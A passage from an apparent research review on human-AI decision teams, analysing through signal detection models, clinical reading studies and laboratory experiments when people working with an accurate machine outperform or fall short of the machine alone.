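| 1 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.420 | 0.482 |
| 1.4 | 0.417 | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.456 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.363 | 0.331 | impossible |

At the higher overlap, the weakest machine makes the human slightly worse, since 0.507 is above 0.500. The last cell is impossible because the machine would share more cues with the human than the human has. At either overlap, the pair eventually does worse than the machine alone. But once the machine is as precise as the human, the pair in this example always gets better as the machine improves. The model therefore supports the claim that a better machine can end complementarity, but not the claim that it makes the pair worse.

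The fourth column shows what the human could achieve by allowing for the overlap. With a machine of precision 2, even this ideal user gains almost nothing, because the machine already has 90% of the human's cues. Double counting explains why the pair does worse than this machine, but the human has so little to add mainly because of the overlap.

### Is automation inevitable?

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable as machines improve. Their own model attaches several conditions to this.

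The human and the machine have to share some cues. If they share none, treating their estimates as independent is correct, and the pair beats the machine however precise the machine becomes. The human's habits also have to stay the same. A human who allowed for the overlap would never do worse than the machine alone, so Amin and colleagues recommend training people and designing displays that separate new information from familiar information.

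The machine also needs access to enough information. In the model, it draws its cues from a limited pool, and its precision can't exceed the whole pool's. Suppose the overlap is 0.45 and the pool limits the machine to 1.3 times the human's precision. At that limit, the machine would be the better judge, but it would still be below the threshold of 1.55, so the pair would remain the best choice.

Overlap can also change. Amin and colleagues show that it stays roughly constant if an improving machine draws more cues at random from the same pool. But new sensors could enlarge the pool, and doctors could spend less time on test results the machine already has and more time talking to patients. However, the model's assumption that people know exactly how precise the machine is favors people. Those who underestimate a strong machine would fall behind it sooner.

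So "inevitable" is too strong as a general forecast, but it is reasonable for tasks where the machine can obtain most of what the human knows and people don't learn to discount the information they have in common with it. That may describe reading a scan better than examining a patient in person.

### Upgrades that move the errors

People who work with a machine for long enough may learn where it fails, which would give them the joint information that Peng and colleagues' rules lack. An upgrade can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a 95% accurate program to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a program that is 98% accurate but, unknown to the doctor, makes errors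 on elderly patients.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with an online game in which players decided whether objects were defective. A machine recommended an answer and was right 80% of the time. Players could accept the recommendation, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or get the correct answer but earn nothing that round. Always accepting would earn nothing on average, so to make money players had to learn which objects the machine got wrong, which might be blue squares, for instance.

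After 75 of the 150 rounds, the machine's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players, the machine still made errors only on the kinds of objects it had got wrong before, or on a subset of them, such as small blue squares. For others, it began to make errors on objects it had previously got right. These players did worse than they would have with the old machine, while upgrades that introduced no new errors improved results.

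This result fits the strongest of the three claims, since the machine improved and the pair got worse. But the machine's accuracy rose by the same five points in every group, so the decline came from the change in which cases it got wrong. The decline also happened while players were relearning where the machine failed, and their performance later stabilised. The game was artificial because players had no skill of their own at judging the objects, so it measured only how well they had learned the machine's weaknesses.

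Ordinary retraining can greatly change which cases a model gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. They measured compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also got right. It ranged from 40% to 76%, even though every model improved with the larger training set. To increase compatibility, they added a penalty during training for errors the old model had not made. Developers could make an upgrade somewhat more compatible with little loss of performance, but high compatibility meant a larger loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the method by fitting the penalty to individual users.

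Compatibility is one reason to choose a slightly less accurate machine. Another, which applies even to a team that has never worked with a different machine, is that minimising the machine's own error may not minimise the pair's. Donahue and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Bansal and others, *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, for this point.

In their two-type example, a machine with errors of 0.2 and 0.6 has an average error of 0.40, and the pair's error is 0.425. A machine with errors of 0 and 0.9 has a higher average error, 0.45, but the pair's error falls to 0.39 because the machine's mistakes are in cases where the doctors mostly rely on themselves.

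### Training a machine to complement people

If it matters this much which cases are wrong, developers could try to choose where the machine makes its errors. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained programs that either answered a case alone or took a fixed penalty to request a person's answer. Developers usually train a program to be as accurate as possible and then work out when it should request help, but Wilder and colleagues trained the program to do both together.

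In one version of the method, the program assigns each training case a number between 0 and 1 for how much to rely on the person, and blends the two answers in that proportion. Training then penalises errors in the blend. Where the program relies almost entirely on the person, its mistakes hardly affect the penalty, so training concentrates on the cases that the program will have to answer alone.

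Joint training was tested on sorting pictures of galaxies and on finding breast cancer in slides of lymph nodes. Pathologists working under time pressure had diagnosed the slides, and more than 68% of their errors fell in a group containing only 10% of the slides. Joint training reduced the machine's error rate on that group from 29% to zero, but the machine made more errors on another group, where the pathologists were almost perfect. Overall, the combined penalty for errors and questions fell by 2%. With only 127 slides, the exact figures are uncertain.

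Joint training helped weak models much more than strong ones. On the galaxies, one version cut the combined loss by an average of 39% for a one-layer network but only about 9% for a two-layer one. On the cancer slides, the reductions were about 5% and at most 2%. A small network can't learn everything, so it matters what it learns. A stronger one makes fewer errors, which leaves less to gain from changing which cases it gets wrong. Joint training also helped more when some errors were worse than others. When Wilder and colleagues made a missed cancer count twice as much as a false alarm, the advantage for one pair of two-layer models rose from nothing to as much as 10%.

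These networks were small by today's standards, but the idea has lasted. In 2026, Amin and colleagues recommended that developers train machines to predict what people miss, because this reduces overlap.

Wilder and colleagues' program chose when to ask a person and then adopted the person's answer. When the person has the final say, a complementary machine's mistakes pose another problem because they look foolish. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested how people respond to such mistakes. They first had 305 people judge whether faces looked over 21, whether defendants would reoffend and whether speed daters wanted to meet again. They used the results to build artificial advisers that were equally accurate within each comparison but erred on either the questions people found hardest or the ones they found easiest.

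Another 596 people answered the questions before and after seeing an adviser's answer. In the first half of the experiment, they also learned whether the adviser had been right, so they could discover its weaknesses. When the adviser disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 43% of the time if it made human-like errors and 26% of the time if it made the opposite kind. They also wrongly rated the human-like adviser as more accurate.

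The complementary adviser still had more influence overall, because it disagreed with people on 57% of questions, while the human-like one disagreed on only 26%. People's final answers were slightly more accurate with the complementary adviser, although the difference was barely statistically significant. People were better at rejecting its bad advice but less willing to accept its good advice. They also ended up further from the accuracy they could have reached by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the machine's.

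## When does the joint system do worse than the machine alone?

A joint system does worse than its machine alone when the human's wrong overrides outnumber the right ones, assuming the human and machine always keep a verdict they agree on. Accepting a wrong verdict can't make the pair do worse than the machine, because the machine alone would have made the same error. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes studies of baggage screening and face matching in which people helped by a more accurate machine did worse than that machine would have done alone.

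An override's chance of being right depends on how often the machine, rather than the person, is wrong when they disagree. Suppose a radiologist is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and errs independently of the machine. The table shows what happens in 1,000 scans with four machines.

| Machine's accuracy | Disagreements | Radiologist right | Machine right | Chance that the machine is wrong |
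|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 320 | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 90% | 260 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 95% | 230 | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 99% | 206 | 8 | 198 | 4% |

Disagreements remain common as the machine improves, because even a perfect machine would disagree with the radiologist on the 200 scans the radiologist gets wrong. But when the radiologist disagrees with the 99% machine, the radiologist is nearly always wrong, whereas in a disagreement with the 80% machine, each is equally likely to be right.

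The radiologist must therefore override more selectively as the machine improves. To break even with the 90% machine, the radiologist has to reject the wrong verdicts they disagree with at 2.25 times the rate of the correct ones they disagree with. This ratio rises to 4.75 for the 95% machine and almost 25 for the 99% machine. A radiologist who caught all eight of the 99% machine's correctable errors would still make the pair less accurate than the machine alone if they also rejected more than eight of the 198 correct verdicts they disagreed with.

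The pair must also do worse than the machine alone if the human overrides it more than twice as often as it errs, whether or not their errors are independent. Correct overrides can't outnumber the machine's errors, so above that rate overrides add more errors than they fix. The limit is 40% of cases for a machine that is right 80% of the time, and 2% for one that is right 99% of the time.

The same level of reliance can lead to very different results, and *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes how to find the best and worst of them. With a strong machine, the best and worst results can be close together. Someone who overrides 10% of the verdicts of a machine that is 99% accurate will be right between 89% and 91% of the time, whichever verdicts they override.

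### Three imperfect rules

Suppose the pair settles its disagreements by a simple rule. Bartlett and McCarley use several such rules as benchmarks for people working with an automated aid.

Under *equal weighting*, the pair adds the human's and the machine's ratings of the evidence without regard to who is more sensitive. If their errors are independent,

joint d′ = (human d′ + machine d′) / √2.

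Under the *coin-flip* rule, the human and the machine share only their verdicts and toss a coin when they disagree. Their joint accuracy is then exactly halfway between the human's and the machine's, even if their errors are correlated, so they do worse than the machine alone by half the reliability gap.

Under *probability matching*, the human defers to the machine with a probability equal to the machine's reliability. With a machine that is right 90% of the time, the human goes along with it in 90% of disagreements, chosen at random. Writing m for the machine's accuracy and h for the human's,

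joint accuracy = m − (1 − m)(m − h).

The joint system's loss relative to the machine alone is again a fraction of the reliability gap, but that fraction gets smaller as the machine improves. The table shows the results for the radiologist with 80% reliability.

| Machine alone | Equal weighting | Coin flip | Probability matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88.3% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 90% | 93.3% | 85.0% | 89.0% |
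| 95% | 96.1% | 87.5% | 94.3% |
| 99% | 98.7% | 89.5% | 98.8% |

Under the coin-flip rule, the pair falls further behind the machine each time the machine improves, and is 9.5 points short of the best one. Under probability matching, the shortfall peaks at 1 point with the 90% machine, then shrinks to 0.2 points as the machine improves. Equal weighting does much better with the first three machines because it uses graded evidence, but the pair is still slightly less accurate than the 99% machine alone.

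Coin flips and probability matching are cases of a general rule. If the human follows the machine in a share r of disagreements, without knowing which ones it has right, the pair falls short of the machine by (1 − r) times the reliability gap. The shortfall therefore depends on how fast reliance rises with reliability. When the machine improves from 90% to 95%, its lead over the radiologist grows from 10 points to 15. To keep the shortfall constant, the share of disagreements in which the radiologist overrides the machine has to fall by a third.

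The strongest of the three claims about better machines is that the pair itself gets worse. For that to happen, people would have to rely on the machine less. A radiologist who followed the 90% machine in 60% of disagreements would have to follow the 95% machine in fewer than 40%. That would be a strange response to a better machine, but it could happen if people didn't know the machine had improved and some other change made them less willing to follow it.

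Bartlett and McCarley compared the rules with what people do. In three experiments, adults judged whether random-dot images were mostly blue or mostly orange. Alone, they were right about 84% of the time. They were told that the machine was right 93% of the time, and with its help they reached about 90%. Their sensitivity was higher than coin flips would have produced and closest to what probability matching would have produced. They would have done better by always deferring to the machine, although in one experiment the evidence for this fell just short of the standard Bartlett and McCarley had set.

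However, the participants probably weren't matching probabilities, because their answers shifted towards the machine's verdicts much less than probability matching would produce. In two of the experiments, the machine also displayed the strength of its evidence as a number, but people who saw it gained no more from the machine's help than those who saw only a verdict. Displaying graded evidence isn't enough to give people the benefits of equal weighting, let alone ideal weighting.

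### Pairs of people

With equal weighting, the pair does worse than the machine alone when the human has less than 41% of the machine's sensitivity. The radiologist who is right 80% of the time falls below that threshold once the machine is right about 98% of the time. Correlated errors raise the threshold: at the correlation of 0.4 that Steyvers and colleagues found, the human needs about 67% of the machine's sensitivity, and the same radiologist makes the pair worse than the machine alone once the machine is right more than 89% of the time.

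The 41% threshold also appears in research on pairs of people. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed each pair two brief displays of six striped patches. One patch in one display had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person chose a display alone, and if they disagreed, they discussed it until they reached a joint answer.

Bahrami and colleagues proposed that people can tell each other how confident they are on each trial, but not how sensitive they are in general. A pair then gives a confident novice as much weight as a confident expert. In the first experiment, the partners had similar sensitivities, and the 15 pairs were on average more sensitive than their better members. In the second, with 11 pairs, the experimenters secretly added visual noise to one or both partners' displays on some trials. When only one partner's display was noisy,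 the pairs were on average no better than the other partner. When one partner had less than 40% of the other's sensitivity, most pairs did worse than their better member.

In a third and fourth experiment, sharing confidence mattered more than getting feedback. In the third, partners could share only their choices, and pairs no longer did better than their better member. This fits the result for independent verdicts, where the best a pair can do is follow its stronger member. In the fourth, partners could talk but never learned whether they had been right, and they still benefited from working together.

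The second experiment only loosely models a radiologist using a program, because the noise changed from trial to trial without warning. The partners couldn't learn whom to discount, whereas a radiologist can look up the program's record. People do seem able to make some use of knowing how reliable a partner is. In *Does interaction matter?*, people who discussed their answers took account of how credible each other's confidence was. When partners differed in reliability, discussion was more accurate than following whoever was more confident.

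A large difference in skill is still a problem. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* recommends direct discussion only for partners whose sensitivity ratio is above about 0.6, a stricter standard than 0.41.

### Discounting the machine's evidence

A person may know that the machine is better and still give its evidence too little weight. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model someone who starts from the weight a rational person would give the machine's evidence and then multiplies it by a trust factor β. If the human's evidence and the machine's don't overlap, their formula can be written as

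joint d′ = (human d′² + β × machine d′²) / √(human d′² + β² × machine d′²).

When β is 1, this is the formula for the ideal pair. Comparing it with the machine's own d′ shows that the pair does worse than the machine when

(human d′ / machine d′)² < 1 − 2β.

If β is at least a half, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the pair never does worse than the machine. A person can therefore give the machine's evidence as little as half the weight it deserves without making the pair do worse than the machine, however good the machine becomes. This result depends on the evidence being independent.

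People may discount more than that. Kong and colleagues estimated a β of 0.285 from an experiment in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker language model. This means people gave the AI's evidence a little more than a quarter of its rational weight. With that β, the formula predicts that the 80% radiologist working with the machine does worse than the machine alone once the machine is right more than 90% of the time.

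The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 21 points. But people with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone, while people with Llama did about as well as the better of the two, person or model, working alone. People treated the two models in nearly the same way, so the difference came mostly from the models. In a simulation, correcting people's trust gained about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama, so the same habit lowered accuracy more when the model was better.

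Kong and colleagues also find that a more capable machine can make the pair less accurate if people count shared evidence twice. By their formula, however, this can happen only while the machine's d′ is less than about 71% of the human's, so the finding does not support the strongest claim once the machine outperforms the human.

### How people settle disagreements

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined how selectively people override AI, using more than 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. The AI was right in 77% of cases. In 21% of cases it contradicted the person's own judgment and was right, and in 13% it contradicted them and was wrong.

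People kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, but also in 66% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. They therefore rejected the AI's answer only 1.2 times as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In every 100 cases, they overrode the AI rightly about 10 times and wrongly about 14 times, which left the pair three or four percentage points less accurate than the AI alone.

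Berger and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy of a person who never departs from a shared verdict and errs independently of the machine:

joint accuracy = hm + h(1 − m) × share of wrong advice rejected + (1 − h)m × share of correct advice accepted.

If the 80% radiologist had the average habits in these datasets, the pair would be right 82.2% of the time with an 80% machine, 84.5% with a 90% machine and 86.6% with a 99% machine. The pair would do worse than the machine alone once the machine passed 83%, only 3 points above the radiologist. But if the radiologist's habits stayed fixed, the pair's accuracy would still rise by about 0.23 points for each extra point of machine accuracy.

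These results can arise because people are poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, or because they are generally reluctant to take advice. Berger and colleagues separate the two faults with signal detection theory, which measures the ability to tell good advice from bad as d′. The averages above correspond to a d′ of only about 0.4. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so people would have gained a lot by accepting more advice indiscriminately. In judging whether book reviews were positive, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so accepting more advice would not have been enough, and people needed to get better at recognising when the AI was right.

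A strong machine therefore makes one of these faults easy to fix in principle. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad can still match the machine by always accepting its advice, though they then can't add anything to its performance.

### Counting right and wrong overrides

Campagner and colleagues give the exact conditions for complementarity in terms of *reliance patterns*. Each pattern has three digits, which show whether the human's first judgment, the machine's verdict and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). Rightly overriding the machine is therefore 101, and wrongly overriding it is 010.

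They define three conditions:

- *Human Correction* holds when right overrides (101) outnumber wrong ones (010).
- *Algorithmic Correction* holds when the human switches from a wrong answer to the machine's right one (011) more often than from a right answer to the machine's wrong one (100).
- *Agreement* holds when the final decision never departs from a verdict that the human and the machine share.

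If the machine is more accurate than the human and Agreement holds, the pair is complementary exactly when Human Correction holds. This is because, under Agreement, the pair's answers differ from the machine's only when the human overrides it, and a pair that is more accurate than the machine is also more accurate than the human.

If the human is more accurate than the machine, Algorithmic Correction is the condition that matters. Campagner and colleagues also give a version that doesn't assume Agreement. In that version, right overrides must outnumber wrong ones by enough to make up for any net loss from departing from verdicts the human and machine share. Right switches to the machine's answer must also outnumber wrong ones by enough to make up for that loss.

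These theorems mostly just count cases, and they don't explain how to get people to override the machine well. But they do show that a common standard for using advice is too weak. That standard is *appropriate reliance*, which Campagner and colleagues define as accepting correct advice that contradicts one's own judgment more often than rejecting it, and rejecting incorrect advice more often than accepting it.

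Suppose the 80% radiologist works with the 99% machine and, when they disagree, makes the right choice 80% of the time, whether the machine is right or wrong. Out of 1,000 scans, the radiologist correctly overrides about six of the machine's errors but also overrides about 40 of its correct answers. The pair is right 95.7% of the time and makes more than four times as many errors as the machine alone, even though the radiologist is doing well by the standard of appropriate reliance.

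### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to about 27,000 readings from seven studies, all of which used the same sequence of steps as the knee study. The table gives the accuracies and the number of readings that followed each of three patterns.

| Study | Human | Machine | Joint | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
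| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 202 | 238 | 21 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 71 | 102 | 12 |
| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 410 | 649 | 75 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 336 | 350 | 61 |
| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 45 | 9 | 5 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 494 | 345 | 141 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 954 | 251 | 540 |

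Complementarity appeared only in the last three studies, where the clinicians were about as accurate as the machine or more accurate. They led by four points on colorectal lesions, by almost three on colitis, and by only three readings out of 288 on the X-rays. In the other four studies, the machine was more accurate than its human partner and wrong overrides outnumbered right ones, so the pair did worse than the machine alone.

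The X-ray study is unusual in breaking the Agreement condition. The orthopaedists corrected 10 errors they had shared with the machine, but they also abandoned 16 answers that both had got right. The pair was still complementary, because right overrides outnumbered wrong ones by 36. It is hard to know how much of the gain to expect elsewhere, because the study had so few readings and the orthopaedists changed their minds so often.

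### Is there a dominance trap?

Campagner and colleagues see a "dominance trap" in these results. They suggest that when a machine has a strong advantage, people can come to rely on it too much and stop catching its errors, which prevents complementarity.

Their own counts don't fit this explanation well. If clinicians had stopped correcting the machine, they should often have given up a right answer for its wrong one, but in the four failures they rarely did. The knee radiologists accepted wrong advice in this way 21 times, but rejected correct advice 238 times. In the other three failures, clinicians rejected correct advice about six to nine times for every time they accepted wrong advice.

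Clinicians who did worse than their machines were, if anything, more resistant to the machines' errors than those in the three successes. In the four failures, clinicians who started with the right answer kept it against the machine's wrong one 85% to 91% of the time. In the three successes, they did so 90% of the time on X-rays, 78% on colitis and 64% on colorectal lesions. The clinicians in the four failures did worse than the machine because they also rejected 59% to 84% of the correct advice that contradicted them.

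A pair that does worse than the machine alone may still lose more by accepting wrong advice than by rejecting correct advice. Experimenters have found such pairs, so *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) warns against inferring from the shortfall that under-use is the main problem. Suppose a machine makes ten errors in 100 cases, and the human starts with the right answer in eight of those ten. If the human corrects only one error and overturns two correct verdicts, the pair gets one fewer case right than the machine. It loses two cases by rejecting correct advice and seven by accepting wrong advice when the human had started with the right answer. In all four clinical failures, by contrast, the larger loss came from rejecting correct advice.

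A simpler explanation of the four failures is how often the machine was right when it disagreed with its human partner. Two of the endoscopy studies are comparable because they belonged to the same project and used the same procedure. When the machine disagreed with them, clinicians rejected about 66% of its correct advice in both studies. They rejected 85% of its wrong advice on inflammation and 78% on colitis, so they handled disagreements slightly better on inflammation. Yet the inflammation pair did slightly worse than its machine alone, while the colitis pair did better than either of its members. Similar habits led to opposite results because the machine was right in 57% of disagreements on inflammation, which made it the stronger partner, but in only 45% on colitis, where it was the weaker one.

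This doesn't rule out a dominance trap in other settings. The clinicians had to give a diagnosis before they saw any advice, which may have made them more attached to their first answers. It also means we can't tell from the counts whether a strong machine makes people look less carefully when its verdict is on the screen from the start. If the clinicians made less effort because they expected help, their first diagnoses would have been less accurate, but we can't check this because the studies' counts include no comparison group that never expected help.

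Another reason for caution is that five of the seven studies, including all four failures, used simulated AI systems. The two that used real systems, on spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, were both successes. A simulated system may misread different scans from a real one, so clinicians may find its errors easier or harder to recognise. The colorectal results also do not independently confirm those of Berger and colleagues, whose ten datasets include the same colonoscopy study.

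## Do people make worse use of a machine as it becomes more reliable?

Each of the seven clinical studies paired its clinicians with a machine of fixed reliability, so none can show how people respond when a machine improves. In the laboratory, experimenters can choose how reliable the machine is and compare people's results with the best possible combination of the human and machine judgments. This comparison shows how much of the machine's information people leave unused.

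Bartlett and McCarley used this method in their dot experiments. They had about 110 adults imagine they were geologists sorting samples of a fictional mineral by colour. Each sample was a square of blue and orange dots, and the more common colour made up only about 52% of the dots. After some practice, each person judged 100 samples alone and 100 with the 93% reliable aid. After every sample, the screen showed whether their answer was right.

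Bartlett and McCarley calculated what each person's sensitivity (d′) would have been if they had used the aid according to each of seven rules. The table shows how far each rule's d′ was above or below the d′ people achieved.

| Rule | How the pair decides | d′ relative to people's |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal weighting | Adds both ratings, weighted by sensitivity | +1.00 |
| Equal weighting | Adds both ratings with equal weight | +0.92 |
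| Ideal cut-off | The person needs less evidence to agree with the aid's verdict than to reject it | +0.69 |
| Either one | Answers "orange" if either the person or the aid does | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Always follows the more sensitive of the two | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid in 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Follows the aid in half of disagreements | −0.27 |

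People's results were closest to the two least efficient rules. The aid raised their d′ by 0.54 on average, about a third of the 1.54 that ideal weighting would have added. In one experiment, winning points for right answers and losing them for wrong ones made little difference.

Two descriptions fit people's answers about equally well. In one, each person follows the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, but the share varies so widely between people that there is no typical value. In the other, people shift their cut-off toward agreeing with the aid, but only about half as far as they should. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the second description, partly because people also adjust their cut-offs too little in other detection tasks, for example when what they are looking for becomes more common.

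### Aids that are right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time

Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, varied the aid's reliability. An aid that was right 85% or 96% of the time made people more sensitive, but a 60% aid didn't help them. Yet their efficiency, meaning how close they came to the ideal pair's sensitivity, was nearly perfect with the 60% aid and poor with the more reliable ones.

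Bartlett (2018) explains in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* that as an aid's reliability falls towards chance, the ideal strategy gets closer to ignoring the aid. People who rely too little on every aid will therefore be close to the ideal strategy when the aid is unreliable.

To see how much accuracy this habit loses, suppose a person with a d′ of 2, who is right 84.1% of the time alone, gets yes-or-no verdicts from each of the three aids and errs independently of them. The table gives the person's accuracy if they ignore the aid, move their cut-off half as far as they should, or move it the full distance.

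| Aid alone | Ignores the aid | Moves halfway | Ideal cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| 85% | 84.1% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
| 96% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 96.6% |

With the 60% aid, what the person does hardly matters. With the 96% aid, moving halfway lowers accuracy by 1.8 points, so the person makes about 50% more errors than an ideal user. The pair is also less accurate than the aid alone, because even an ideal user would beat this aid by less than a point. The person has the same habit in all three rows, so efficiency can fall without people getting worse at using machines.

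Real people did a little worse than this. In the experiments with the 93% aid, moving halfway would have given an accuracy of about 92%, but people reached only about 90%. The wide differences between people may explain some of the gap.

These results count against the strongest of the three claims about better machines, because people did better with the good aids than with the poor one. Efficiency is separate from all three claims, since it compares the pair with an ideal pair rather than with its better member. But low efficiency makes the middle claim, that the pair does worse than the machine alone, more likely to be true of a strong machine. An ideal pair is only slightly better than a strong machine alone, so wasting a little information is enough to erase the advantage.

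But efficiency doesn't always fall. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students inspect simulated factory products with either a weak or a strong aid. Everyone practised with feedback, but in the main test only half learned after each decision whether they had been right. The table gives their d′ and my calculation of the d′ they would have achieved with ideal use of each aid's verdicts.

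| | Weak aid (d′ 1.05) | Strong aid (d′ 2.6) |
|---|---|---|
| **Person alone** | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| **With the aid, no feedback** | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| **With the aid and feedback** | 1.61 | 2.48 |
| **Ideal use of the aid** | 1.98 | 2.83 |

Without feedback, people achieved 81% of the ideal d′ with the weak aid and 71% with the strong one, the same downward pattern. With feedback, the figure rose from 81% to 88%. Even then, people did slightly worse than the strong aid would have done alone. People also did worse with the weak aid than without it, so they were not simply ignoring poor advice. Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because people in the dot experiments also had it and still used a good aid badly.

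### A recent test with three levels of reliability

In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) ran a similar test with simulated subway security checks. Graduate students looked for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images of bags, with a simulated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. In one condition, the aid gave only two verdicts, "Danger" and "Safe". In another, it could also give two less certain verdicts, "Warning" and "Possible safe".

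With two verdicts, the pair became more sensitive as the aid improved, while its lead over the aid alone shrank from about 70% to 41% to 11%. The shrinking lead doesn't by itself show that people add less to a better machine, because it compares the pair only with the machine. Zhou puts the students' own d′ at roughly 2, higher than that of the 70% and 80% aids. If that is right, the pair with the 70% aid, which had a d′ of about 1.8, did worse than the student alone. Dividing the pair's d′ by that of its better member gives ratios of about 0.9, 1.2 and 1.1 as the aid improves, so the pair gained most when student and aid were fairly evenly matched.

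With four verdicts, the pair's sensitivity rose between the 70% and 80% aids and then fell to 1.87 with the 90% aid, well below the 2.56 of the aid alone. This fall fits the strongest claim, which predicts that a pair gets worse as its machine improves. But each level of reliability had only six students, and the differences between levels in this condition were not statistically significant. Zhou also excluded a student for being less accurate than the aid, on the grounds that he had probably misunderstood the task, which is a poor reason for exclusion in a study of whether pairs do worse than their machines.

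All these studies used simulated aids. Kong and colleagues came closer to testing real AI systems in their experiment with GPT-4o and the weaker Llama model, and they also found that people treated the two models much alike and performed worse than the better one.

### Baggage and faces

The waste also occurs with images more realistic than coloured dots. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) asked people to look for a knife in X-ray images of luggage, with an aid that was again right 93% of the time. Performance was closest to the coin-flip rule, which is worse than people managed with the dots. Over three experiments, it made little difference when the aid's verdict appeared, how certain people were about what they were looking for, or how common knives were.

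Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, tested people's ability to judge whether two photographs show the same person, a skill border officers use every day. Their simulated system was based on a real one that had classified all 168 pairs of photographs correctly. To give people errors to correct, they reversed its answers on the pairs that had been hardest for it.

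In the first experiment, the system was right on 97.6% of pairs of faces, and people knew this. They scored 75.5% alone and 83.5% with its help. A control group who worked alone throughout stayed at 75%, so practice doesn't explain the gain. In a second experiment, the system also showed how similar it rated the two faces, and people's scores rose from 76% to 87%. People who were good at matching faces were no better than others at using the system.

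In both experiments, the pair made several times as many errors as the system alone. Someone who followed the system in a random 36% of disagreements would have done as well as the people in the first experiment. The equivalent figure is about 49% for the second experiment and 67% for the dot task. The tasks were different, and people may feel surer of their judgment of a face than of a cloud of dots, so these figures don't show that people follow more reliable machines less.

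People also accepted some of the system's errors. In the first experiment, when the system wrongly judged two photographs of one person to show different people, accuracy on those pairs fell by 5 percentage points. When it wrongly judged photographs of two people to show the same person, accuracy fell by 15 points. In the control group, accuracy rose by 5 points on the first kind of pair and fell by 3 on the second. Only four pairs had wrong verdicts, so the exact sizes of these changes mean little, but people were evidently not just ignoring the machine.

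The last experiment gave people an unusually good chance to help. The system was right on 90.5% of pairs, and all its errors were on pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly when alone. People who kept their own answers on the pairs it got wrong and followed it on the rest would have been right about 99% of the time. Instead, they often accepted its errors, overruled many of its correct verdicts, and did worse than the system alone. Having different weaknesses from the machine was not enough, because people couldn't tell when it was wrong.

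In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) later reanalysed all five face-matching experiments using the rules from the dot studies. People's results were again closest to the least efficient rules.

These results may not apply to people at work. Most participants were students or volunteers recruited online, and they used the aid for less than an hour. The face-matching experiments took 18 minutes on average, with no time limit on each decision. A busy border officer might follow the system more, given the finding of a later study, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. A screener who has used one system for years has also had far more chances to learn its weaknesses.

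But professional experience doesn't necessarily make people better judges. Carragher and Hancock cite a study in which passport officers were no better on average than untrained people at matching unfamiliar faces, with individual scores ranging from 57% to 95%. According to In-Mind, studies of expert baggage screeners have found human-machine pairs that did worse than the machine alone. The experienced clinicians in the four failed clinical studies rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted them.

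### Why do people hold back?

In-Mind's article gives three explanations for why people overrule machines that outperform them. It draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey, *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance*.

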